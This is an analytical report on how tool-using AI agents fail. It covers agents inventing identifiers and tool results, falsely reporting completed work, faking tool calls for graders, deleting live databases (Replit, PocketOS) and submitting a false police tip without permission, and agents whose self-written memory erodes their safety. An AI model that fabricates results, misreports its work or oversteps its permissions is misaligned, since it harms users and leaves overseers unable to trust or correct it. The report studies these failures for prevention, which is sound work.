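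A false value can also make a working tool return a misleading result. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed factory data. When asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent searched for "BOND-1", a station that did not exist. It found no records, took this to mean that there were no failures, and reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a later experiment with 72 tool calls, the agent's model made up 43% of the identifiers. The test was small and used tools that accepted any text as an identifier, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

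The refund agent could make the same mistake when it checks whether a customer has already had a refund. If it searches under an invented customer number that belongs to no one, the database will correctly return no earlier payment, and the agent may then pay the same customer twice.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, estimated how much harm one wrong argument in a tool call does. In simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks, the experiment replaced a value in the agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier, and compared each outcome with an unaltered run of the same task and model. Over 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rise was about 45 percentage points when the altered call and all later calls ran without an error message. The overall rise was smaller partly because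 two of the seven models seldom made a valid call.

### Results that no tool returned

Agents sometimes report a tool's result without having run the tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, and traced much of it to the harness, which let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same piece of text. When the harness found a final answer, it ended the run without executing the call. In effect, the model wrote "look up the weather in Mumbai" and then made up the weather.

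The most likely text after a database query is a database result, so a model that keeps generating after a query can invent one. Harnesses normally prevent this by stopping the model after each call and inserting the real result. Most of the 13 models in Gurram's study are old by the standards of late 2026, so the cause of the invented results is more informative than the rates in the study.

Models may also have improved. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic found that its earlier models frequently wrote out fake tool calls and results, as if a database had replied. Claude Mythos Preview instead said it did not have the tool and offered an alternative.

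A tool may also run but return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* compares six kinds of unusable reply that the tool marked as successful. The table gives the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, under a prompt typical of business use, stated an unsupported value or made up an excuse for not giving one. Almost all of these fabrications were unsupported values.

| What the tool returned | Unsupported value or invented excuse |
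|---|---|
| A redaction mark in place of the value | 45.3% |
| A garbled value | 23.3% |
| An out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A record without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A reply cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The model did worst when something else appeared where the value should have been. It sometimes made up a plausible value and sometimes gave the garbled text as the answer. Only one of the study's 5,111 responses gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. For the retailer, these results suggest that a masked order number may be riskier than a missing one. Each figure comes from 86 cases and a single model, although three other models showed the same general pattern.

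### False beliefs about the current state

A correct result can still mislead an agent that is mistaken about what the result refers to. According to Nik Pash, who built an agent called Lobstar Wilde, the agent gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency in February 2026 because of such a mistake (*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash).

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, and gave it a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. When people begged it for money online, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens, sent them to one of the beggars and posted a witty remark.

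One day the agent stopped responding. Its conversation contained a tool call whose name exceeded the provider's 200-character limit, and the provider now rejected any request that included the conversation. Pash tried compaction, but that also required a model call and failed with the same error. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important information to files before compaction, but only when the context is nearly full, so it had not prompted this one. Pash had to start a new session.

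The new session loaded the files that described the agent's personality and tools, but these files had no record of the 52 million tokens. Pash told the agent to read its old conversations. It learned from them that it routinely bought tokens and gave them away, but not that it already owned a large number of them.

A man then asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in another cryptocurrency) to pay for his uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own tokens and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the entire balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent it all to the man.

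The balance was accurate, but the agent confabulated its explanation of it. At the price implied by Pash's figures, $300 would have bought about 35,000 tokens, so the agent was wrong by a factor of about 1,500. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have revealed the mistake.

Pash's account is detailed but not entirely consistent. He writes that knowledge of the original tokens existed only in the lost conversation, yet the agent could read transcripts of that conversation, so the evidence may have been available to it. The agent sent everything it had, which counts against the rival explanation that it misplaced a decimal point, since such an error would have matched the whole balance only by coincidence.

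The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. At the market price, Pash puts it at roughly $450,000 and the news site SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at about $441,000. But SolanaFloor reports that the recipient sold all the tokens within about 15 minutes for only around $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers for so many at once. The agent had also received nearly all of them for free. By contrast, a retailer that issues an $80 refund loses the full $80.

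An agent can be mistaken about which messages are its own. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe two weeks in February 2026 when twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that also ran on OpenClaw. One agent, Flux, saw its own earlier messages in a shared chat and thought a second copy of itself had written them. It began posting its source code publicly so that the two could compare notes. After about six minutes, it realized the messages were its own and ended the conversation.

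### Reports of work not done

*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report by comparing two yes-or-no judgements. The first, φ_exec, equals 1 if the record of the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, φ_report, equals 1 if the agent's final report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is unfaithful when

φ_report > φ_exec

If a payment fails and the refund agent tells the customer so, φ_report and φ_exec are both 0 and the report is faithful. If the agent instead tells the customer that the money is on its way, φ_report is 1 and φ_exec is still 0.

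The opposite mismatch, in which an agent finishes a task without reporting it, can also cause trouble. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. One model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving. A refund agent that did not register a completed refund might pay the customer again.

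*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) is the closest test to the refund case. It analysed 9,876 customer-service conversations between agents and simulated customers. A program compared the final state of the database with what the task required. One agent told its customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

In the airline and retail tasks, false claims of success made up 45–48% of failures. Because most runs succeeded, these claims occurred in about one in ten conversations in those two areas. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but Advani found that this reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

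In the telecom tasks, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of their failures. The simulated customers could check the state of the system themselves, which may have kept the agents accurate. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks also differed from the others in other ways.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested newer models on tasks that were long but possible. They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and used the record of tool calls to check which files the agents had opened. They applied a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had read a single distinctive line. All the files fitted into each model's context, so the agents had room to read every one.

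The agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs the final report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The models differed in how they misled, as these results from 100 runs each show:

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
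| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. In a separate experiment, the researchers required agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents. More runs then covered every file, but for every model, at least 83% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

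These rates apply to demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Developers' own tests can produce very different rates. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of Anthropic's published results by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 100 file reviews. Both figures can be right because the tests differ, but a retailer should not assume that a low rate on one kind of report will hold for another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, describes it as less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks.

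*Done, But Not Sure* notes that an agent that falsely reports success may have misjudged the state of the task, or may end its runs with "done" by default, whatever the evidence. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training encourages false reports when graders see a convincing summary but not the work behind it. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guesses in a similar way. Their experiment did not test the idea, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims that its o3 model made about its own actions. To address the problem, OpenAI added impossible tasks to training and rewarded honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change but were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews.

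*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that took a drastic action and then falsely reported the result. A researcher, Natalie, told the agent, Ash, a made-up password as a secret and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash proposed resetting its email account, which it called a "nuclear" option, and she approved. The reset removed the email program from Ash's machine, so Ash could no longer use its mailbox. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but its owner, Chris, logged in to the email provider's website and found the message still there.

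The agent had deleted its access to the email but reported that it had deleted the email itself. The next day it published a post about its success under the title "Nuclear options work". This is one case from a study designed to find weaknesses, so it does not show how often such reports occur. A check on such a report has to look at the system the user cares about, because a search on Ash's machine would have found no email and appeared to confirm the report.

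### Replit and the value of a confession

An incident in July 2025 combined several of these errors. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing a programming agent made by Replit. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said the agent had also filled a database with some 4,000 people who did not exist.

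The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, ignored his instructions and panicked when its queries came back empty. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," it added. The model produced this confession the same way it produced its other messages, by continuing the text in its context. That text now included the deletion and an upset user's questions, and in human writing an apology that mentions panic is a natural continuation. Many readers would still take the confession as an explanation of what went wrong.

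The context may preserve an agent's commands and any reasoning it wrote down, but it contains no separate record of why the model chose those commands. Models can also be wrong about how they reach their answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. They traced the computation and found that the network had instead combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit.

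Agents can get simple facts wrong in their confessions too. The Replit agent wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although the data was recoverable. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion. Lobstar Wilde posted that it had meant to send a beggar $4, according to SolanaFloor, but the intended gift was worth about $300.

A confession is still useful as a list of claims to check. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, so that claim does not depend on the agent's word. Investigators could use logs to check whether its queries came back empty, but not whether it panicked.

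The log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write to it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents expected a grader to read the records of their runs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Faking evidence for a grader goes beyond confabulation, but either would mislead an investigator who relied on the records.

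The retailer could learn more about why the refund agent invented an order number by rerunning the step than by asking the agent. Following the frozen-context approach of Zhang and colleagues, it could restore the text the agent saw just before the error, change one element and run the step many times. If the agent usually invents a number after a blank reply but asks for help after a clear error message, the blank reply was part of the cause, even if the agent later gave a different explanation.

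## Improvised substitutes when a task is blocked

A clear error message makes an agent less likely to invent a missing fact, but the agent still has to do something next. Suppose the refund agent has the right customer, the right order and an approved refund, and the payment tool returns the error "card expired". The agent has no missing value to invent. It can report the problem or look for another way to return the money.

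If the agent looks for a way around the expired card, it tends to follow a sequence. It keeps the goal, because the customer's request and the retailer's instructions are still in its context, unchanged. It then looks for other means and finds a second card on the customer's record, a tool for issuing store credit and a tool for bank transfers. Finally, it uses one of them, treating technical access as permission.

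The mistake usually lies in the final step, where the context gives the agent little help. A tool's description explains how to use the tool but seldom when the retailer would want it used. An unauthorised payment produces the same confirmation as an authorised one. Error messages can also mislead, because some report a fault and others a decision, yet both reach the model as text after a failed call. Trying another route is sensible after "service unavailable", but after "refund exceeds your limit" it defeats the purpose of the limit.

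Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In September 2026 Anthropic assessed incidents in which its models had taken harmful actions during cybersecurity tests. It found that the models never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercises, although in some cases they tried to stop.

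### Legitimate and unauthorised workarounds

Three questions separate a legitimate workaround from an unauthorised one. Has the goal changed? Has the object changed, meaning the account, file or person that the action affects? Has the authority changed, meaning whose permission the action relies on? If all three are the same, the agent has only found a new route to what somebody already approved. If any has changed, the agent needs permission for the change. For the expired card, the answers might look like this:

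| What the agent does next | What has changed | Permission needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tries the payment again a minute later | Nothing | No |
| Uses a second payment service that the retailer has approved for refunds | Only the route | No |
| Issues store credit | The goal, since the customer asked for money | Yes |
| Pays a different card on the customer's record | The object, since that card may belong to someone else | Yes |
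| Pays with a manager's password that it found in a file | The authority | Yes |

Whether a substitute changes the goal depends on how precisely one states the goal. Store credit changes the goal "refund order 48213 to the card that paid for it", but neither store credit nor a refund of twice the amount changes the goal "satisfy the customer". An agent can make nearly any substitute look faithful by describing its task loosely enough, so the test has to use the goal as the person stated it, with its conditions.

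The question about the object has a different weakness, because an agent may be wrong about what its action will affect. It can mistakenly answer "the same object" and pay a stranger. Before an action that is hard to undo, the agent needs evidence of what the action will change.

A change of goal, object or authority does not necessarily make the outcome bad. Many customers would accept store credit, but that is for the customer and the retailer to decide, and asking them usually causes only a short delay.

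### The company that was not in the database

The December 2025 study *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* contains examples of both kinds. Its researchers read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each of three models on each of ten tasks. The models were IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1. The tasks involved creating files, copying lines from long texts, and calculating figures from spreadsheets and databases.

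Some adaptations were what any user would want, because they changed only how the agent carried out the task. The harness accepted only one tool call at a time, but nobody had told the models this, due to an oversight. Maverick usually tried to make several calls at once, read the error message and then made them one by one. When a task called for files in a folder that did not exist, DeepSeek created the folder.

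The study groups the failures into four patterns:

- **Acting before checking.** Agents guessed the names of database tables and columns when they could have looked them up.
- **Substituting for something missing.** Agents replaced an absent item with a similar one, or relaxed the conditions of the search.
- **Distraction by irrelevant data.** In a task with unnecessary tables, DeepSeek multiplied a product's price by the order amount in 10 of 30 runs, although the order amount was already the revenue it needed.
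- **Breaking down under load.** Agents wrote malformed tool calls or repeated themselves endlessly, often while trying to fix earlier errors.

When agents could not read their data, they sometimes invented replacements, so the substitution was also a confabulation. After Maverick failed to get its code to read a customer file, it proposed a "hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5, and saved those figures as its answer. In a similar task, Granite tried to open spreadsheet files with a database tool. In some runs it never recovered from this mistake. It created new tables, filled them with a few made-up rows and calculated its answers from those.

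An agent can also make a substitution after finding out the truth. One database task had six questions, and some runs included a company that had no records, so the correct answer was 0. In its successful runs, DeepSeek confirmed that the company was missing and answered 0. In some of its failed runs, it also confirmed this but then used the figures of a company with a similar name. It could also fail by dropping the company condition, so that the answer covered every company in the database.

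The search had worked, so better searching would not have prevented this error. By the three questions, the agent changed the object, and it also changed the goal when it dropped the condition. DeepSeek often acknowledged the substitution in its reasoning, but the task called for a file of answers, and anyone who read only that file would have seen an ordinary number.

The researchers also ran the task with two added instructions, which told the agent to examine the database's structure first and to answer 0 if a company was missing. DeepSeek's successes rose from 127 of 240 runs (53%) to 210 of 240 (88%). Confusion over missing companies almost disappeared, though the gain can't be attributed to the second instruction alone because both were added together. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the instructions had not mentioned and where the agent continued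 to improvise.

The study suggests that training models to be helpful causes the substitutions, but it did not test this. Its other main conclusion was that the ability to recover from errors predicted success better than getting things right the first time. DeepSeek, the best of the three models at recovering, was also one of the two that substituted companies. Training an agent to give up at the first obstacle would stop the substitutions but also make it much less useful.

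### PocketOS

A wrong substitution in the database task produced a wrong number, but one in April 2026 destroyed live data at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the programming agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into an obstacle.

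The agent encountered a credential mismatch, meaning the login details in use did not match those the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. It guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. But the volume held the live database, and Railway kept the backups there too. A single call to Railway's interface deleted the database and backups in nine seconds.

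PocketOS was out of service for 30 hours. It restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says the data added since that backup was permanently lost, but *Computing* reports that Railway recovered the data after two days.

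The account of the guess comes from the agent's later answer to Crane, in which it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." Such confessions are weak evidence of why an agent acted. The agent's statements are more useful where an investigator could check them against a log, such as that it had not read Railway's documentation and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

If the account is right, the incident follows the sequence closely. The agent kept working on its task, found a drastic way to clear the obstacle and had the access to carry it out. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to "misinterpreting a routine task". This seems wrong. The agent misjudged what the deletion would affect and went ahead without permission, but nothing suggests that it misunderstood its task.

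The model can be faulted for deleting a storage volume on a guess when it could have asked. Nobody had requested the deletion, and it was irreversible. The model also had a written rule which, as the agent quoted it, forbade destructive "git commands", which alter a project's stored code, unless the user asked for them. A rule that names particular commands doesn't cover others that can cause the same harm. This one did not strictly apply to deleting a storage volume, although any engineer would have understood its purpose.

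Crane blamed Railway more than the agent. Railway's interface carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the agent's access token, a digital key, was broad enough to give it access to the live system from the test system. Railway had also been encouraging its customers to use programming agents. Jacobs largely agrees that weak safeguards turned one bad decision into a disaster. Others replied to Crane that PocketOS was responsible because it had let an agent work where it could reach live data. Crane is not a neutral judge, since PocketOS chose both the agent and the host.

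The first reading, about the model's behaviour, explains why the agent attempted the deletion, and the second, about permissions, explains why it affected paying customers. If the token had been limited to the test system, Railway would have rejected the call. If the backups had been stored elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored its data without waiting two days for Railway. Neither measure would have made the agent ask first, but both would have worked whichever model was running. The second reading is therefore the better guide to prevention, even for someone who thinks the model behaved worse than Railway did.

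Computing argues that "just use a better model" is not an adequate reply, since Opus 4.6 was already well regarded. The argument goes too far, because a model can be good at programming and still bad at leaving things alone. Whether better models overstep less has to be measured.

### A false tip to the police

Agents can also overstep when nothing blocks them. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several cases. In one, a Claude model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. The form was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a real website where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases.

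Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to an automated test that involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page described an unsolved homicide and included a tip form, which the model filled in and submitted at 11:27 p.m. on July 18. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator. It asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

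The site's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7 (a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8). The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not noticed the tip themselves, and the spam marking would have given them no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test.

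Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view of these cases. This is plausible, since a model that has to perform an example task on a page with a tip form will readily write an example tip. The tip is still a confabulation, because the model claimed to have seen something it could not have seen, and the tip would have misled a detective who followed it up even if the model did not intend to deceive.

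No obstacle set off this sequence, so "persistence" describes it poorly. As in the PocketOS case, the model treated access as permission. Its instructions forbade it to log in anywhere, open an account, buy anything, give personal data or send anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. As with the rule about git commands, the people who wrote the list had not thought of this case. The model kept the same goal but applied it to a real murder inquiry instead of an example, and nobody at Anthropic had the authority to approve a false witness statement.

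Anthropic's report also covers other cases, some involving US government websites, in which models submitted forms they should not have or worked around technical and payment restrictions. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. That description fits the known outcome of the tip, but that outcome was due more to a spam filter than to anything in the test.

### How often models overstep

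The closest measurement of behavior like the refund agent's comes from Adelante's *haiku-4.5 for customer support agents*, a benchmark report on the same model that sent the tip. In 6 of 18 cases designed to tempt the agent into a forbidden action, it took the action, typically by sending a replacement because the customer demanded one. It also told customers reassuring falsehoods, such as that an order had arrived "yesterday" when it had only been dispatched. The agent handed over 79% of the cases that required a person, and only 13% of those it could have solved itself. Adelante attributes the failures to excessive compliance, since the agent resolved almost everything and kept customers happy. Eighteen cases are too few for a precise rate, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025.

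Anthropic's own tests show marked improvement in its larger models. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a total failure rate of 0.8% on one test, compared with 25.0% for the earlier Opus 4.5. Another test measured destructive behaviour in programming work under "prefill", in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's output and the model continues it. Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, behaved destructively in 40–48% of these cases, compared with 18–25% for Mythos Preview.

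The prefilled cases are deliberately difficult, so neither range estimates how often the models destroy things in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative. It suggests that a better model would have reduced the risk at PocketOS, but not enough to justify giving it the same token. Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5, had low failure rates in tests, yet both appear in Bot Mutiny's account of the October cases.

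Anthropic also monitored Mythos Preview's work, and *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual outputs. Even a low rate can mean frequent circumventions if an agent produces many completions. If each refund takes five completions, the refund agent produces 500 a minute, and a rate of 0.01% would mean one circumvention every 20 minutes on average. The actual rate for a refund system could be much lower or higher, depending on how often the agent meets an obstacle and what else its tools allow it to do.

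## Agents that revise their own memory and rules

If the refund agent saves a note about an improvised step, such as sending a refund to a second card when the first has expired, later runs may repeat that step for other customers. The step then becomes a lasting change in how the agent works.

The model itself stays the same throughout, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, explain. After a task, the agent condenses what happened, and any feedback, into a short text and adds it to a memory *M*. When a new task *x* arrives, the harness retrieves the relevant entries, *M*(*x*), and places them in the context with the task. The output *y* is then

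*y* = π_θ([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

where π is the model and θ its weights, the numbers that training sets. Only *M* changes. A retailer that approved one version of the model would still be running that version, even though the agent now behaves differently.

Agents can also store changes in the tools they write or in the order of their steps. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) also tested both kinds of change in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The refund agent, for example, might rewrite its lookup tool to accept a surname, or move the policy check to after the payment.

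This kind of learning is already a commercial feature. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns and rewrites the agents' memory. The process can combine lessons from several agents. Customers choose whether the changes take effect automatically or only after a person reviews them.

### How one refund becomes a policy

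A customer asks for a refund on headphones three weeks after the return period ended. The agent pays, and the customer gives it the top rating. When the agent reviews its day, it saves the lesson "refund late returns if the customer is upset, because this leads to high ratings". The next time it handles a late return, the agent reads the lesson, pays and gets another high rating, which seems to confirm the lesson. If 5% of the agent's refunds come to depend on this lesson, the agent makes five unwarranted refunds a minute. In ten hours that is 3,000 refunds, worth $240,000.

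The inference was poor from the start. One case cannot show whether the refund or the polite reply earned the rating, and a rating measures what the customer wanted, not what the retailer allows. The lesson also omits the circumstances of the first refund, which may have been right if the parcel had arrived late. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, stresses that information can be harmless where it arose but unsafe once an agent reuses it more widely. Success in one case is evidence that a lesson is useful, but it does not give the agent permission to apply the lesson elsewhere.

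Shao and colleagues observed nearly the same sequence in a simulated customer-service job. An agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had then begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

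In a larger test, the researchers wrote histories of past actions and ratings for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Seven models read these histories before handling a new request. On average, 71.8% of their choices were actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, the models never chose such actions. An instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers designed the histories to draw the models toward these actions, so the figures show how easily a bad pattern can mislead an agent, but not how often one would arise in ordinary work.

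The study also found that a programming agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it saved strategies from its own work and 54.4% afterward. Agents that created and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5% of test cases. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier, and later research has examined why the problem occurs and whether newer models avoid it.

### What later studies changed

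Agents can become less cautious by learning from harmless experience. Zhao and colleagues let agents based on seven models learn only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones, and all seven became more likely to comply. On one set of harmful web tasks, the compliance rate rose from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the increase came from the content of the memories rather than the longer context.

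They attribute the change to the agents' records, which mostly covered how to complete tasks and seldom when to refrain. A refund agent's memory of successful refunds would have the same bias. Adding records of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked saved "skills", or reusable instructions, from one task to the next. The researchers tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them deliberately harmful. The researchers then cleared everything except the skills and gave the agents three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had written unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them for the new tasks, and 15 caused harm by following them.

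When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful training tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Their final tasks differed from those of Zhao and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with this. Zhao and colleagues asked for something harmful and measured whether the agent complied, while Mao and colleagues asked for something harmless and measured whether the agent did harm anyway. For the retailer, the two results suggest that an agent that has seen only proper refunds may be easier to talk into an improper refund, but is unlikely to make one unasked.

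Memory can also deteriorate when an agent keeps rewriting it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each. After repeated passes, it could solve only about 54% of the same puzzles. In a further test, newer models managed their own memory over 400 steps:

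| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Memory helped every model at first, and Sonnet 5 kept part of the gain. Performance later declined, partly because the models merged unrelated cases and partly because they dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In the refund system, "accept a photo as proof of damage for orders under $20" might become "accept a photo as proof of damage". Editing existing lessons did the most harm. With GPT-5.4, accuracy was 43.2% when the model rewrote its lessons in place and 76.6% when it kept the original records. A retailer should therefore keep the original cases so that someone can check each lesson against the evidence.

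### AllPath: before and after automatic approval

These experiments ended in a score, but *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that revised its own rules while running continuously. The agent has operated since August 2026 and trades on a "paper" account, which uses live market prices but no real money.

Each of its strategies is a text file containing a reason for the investment and rules for buying and selling. Ordinary code checks the rules against current prices and carries them out. Every night a session of Claude Opus 5 reviews the day and may propose changes to the strategies, but it cannot place orders itself.

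Before a change takes effect, code checks that the strategy file is still identical to the one the agent started from and that the version number increases. It also checks that the proposal changes only the reason and the rules, so the agent cannot give itself more authority or switch off monitoring. The check on the file prevents an old proposal from silently undoing a newer change, a fault that a reviewer found before release.

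From August 11 to 27, every proposal from the nightly review also needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six. The first corrected a serious error in a strategy for Nvidia shares. The strategy file allowed purchases only when the shares made up less than "12" of the portfolio, meaning 12%, but the system measured that proportion as a decimal, such as 0.12, so the limit never blocked anything.

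The operator vetoed the other two proposals. Prices had risen too far for the agent's planned purchases at lower prices to go through, so the agent proposed adding purchases near the new market price. Both proposals were coherent and passed every code check, but the operator thought that semiconductor shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall.

From the evening of August 27 until October 2, proposals from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. The review made 56 proposals across the paper account and a second account that mirrored the operator's real holdings without placing orders. All of them passed, and each took effect within about two minutes. Passing is weak evidence of a proposal's quality, because the checks test whether a change is valid, not whether it is wise.

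The agent added 19 rules in this period, and the operator later removed 11 of them through a separate chat channel, where changes still needed approval. The removed rules had been in place for a median of eight days, with a range of 1 to 17. On August 31, for example, the agent gave four strategies the same rule for selling options, and the operator removed it from all four on September 8. These count as four of the 11 removals, so the operator reversed fewer than 11 separate decisions.

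The six human approval decisions also took time, with a median of 8.8 hours and a range of 11 minutes to 80.7 hours. The longest ran over a weekend. The old rule stays in force while a proposal waits for approval, so the delay only postpones any benefit of the change. With automatic approval, the new rule operates until somebody notices a problem, and in eight days the refund agent would issue about 1.15 million refunds.

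The comparison does not show that either arrangement is safer. Zhang, the operator, is also the paper's first author and recorded the reason for the vetoes from memory some weeks later. The two periods came one after the other, in different markets. No real money was at stake, which may have affected how carefully the operator reviewed the proposals. Removing a rule also does not prove that it was wrong, because the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. The evidence does show that a rule can pass every code check even though the owner does not want it.

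In both periods, the agent could also add to its memory without the operator's approval. Code checked each entry for suspicious content, and the paper account accumulated 141 lessons. In one lesson, the agent cited two trades that had gone through slightly beyond their price limits and attributed this to slow approval. It instructed later sessions to treat the limits as zones of about 1% either way, and not to count trades inside a zone as a fault in the rule. The explanation may be right, but the lesson also teaches the agent to overlook a type of discrepancy.

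Zhang and Li list 20 defects and incidents, most of which a reviewer caught before the code went into use. The most instructive ones from live operation had little to do with the quality of the agent's reasoning:

| What happened | What detected it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| All four live strategies stayed in "draft" for days, so their automatic sell rules were inactive. | The operator | Every page now marks strategies that nothing is monitoring. |
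| The system displayed the time of an order as the time of the trade, which misled the operator for 17 hours. | The operator | The two times have separate labels. |
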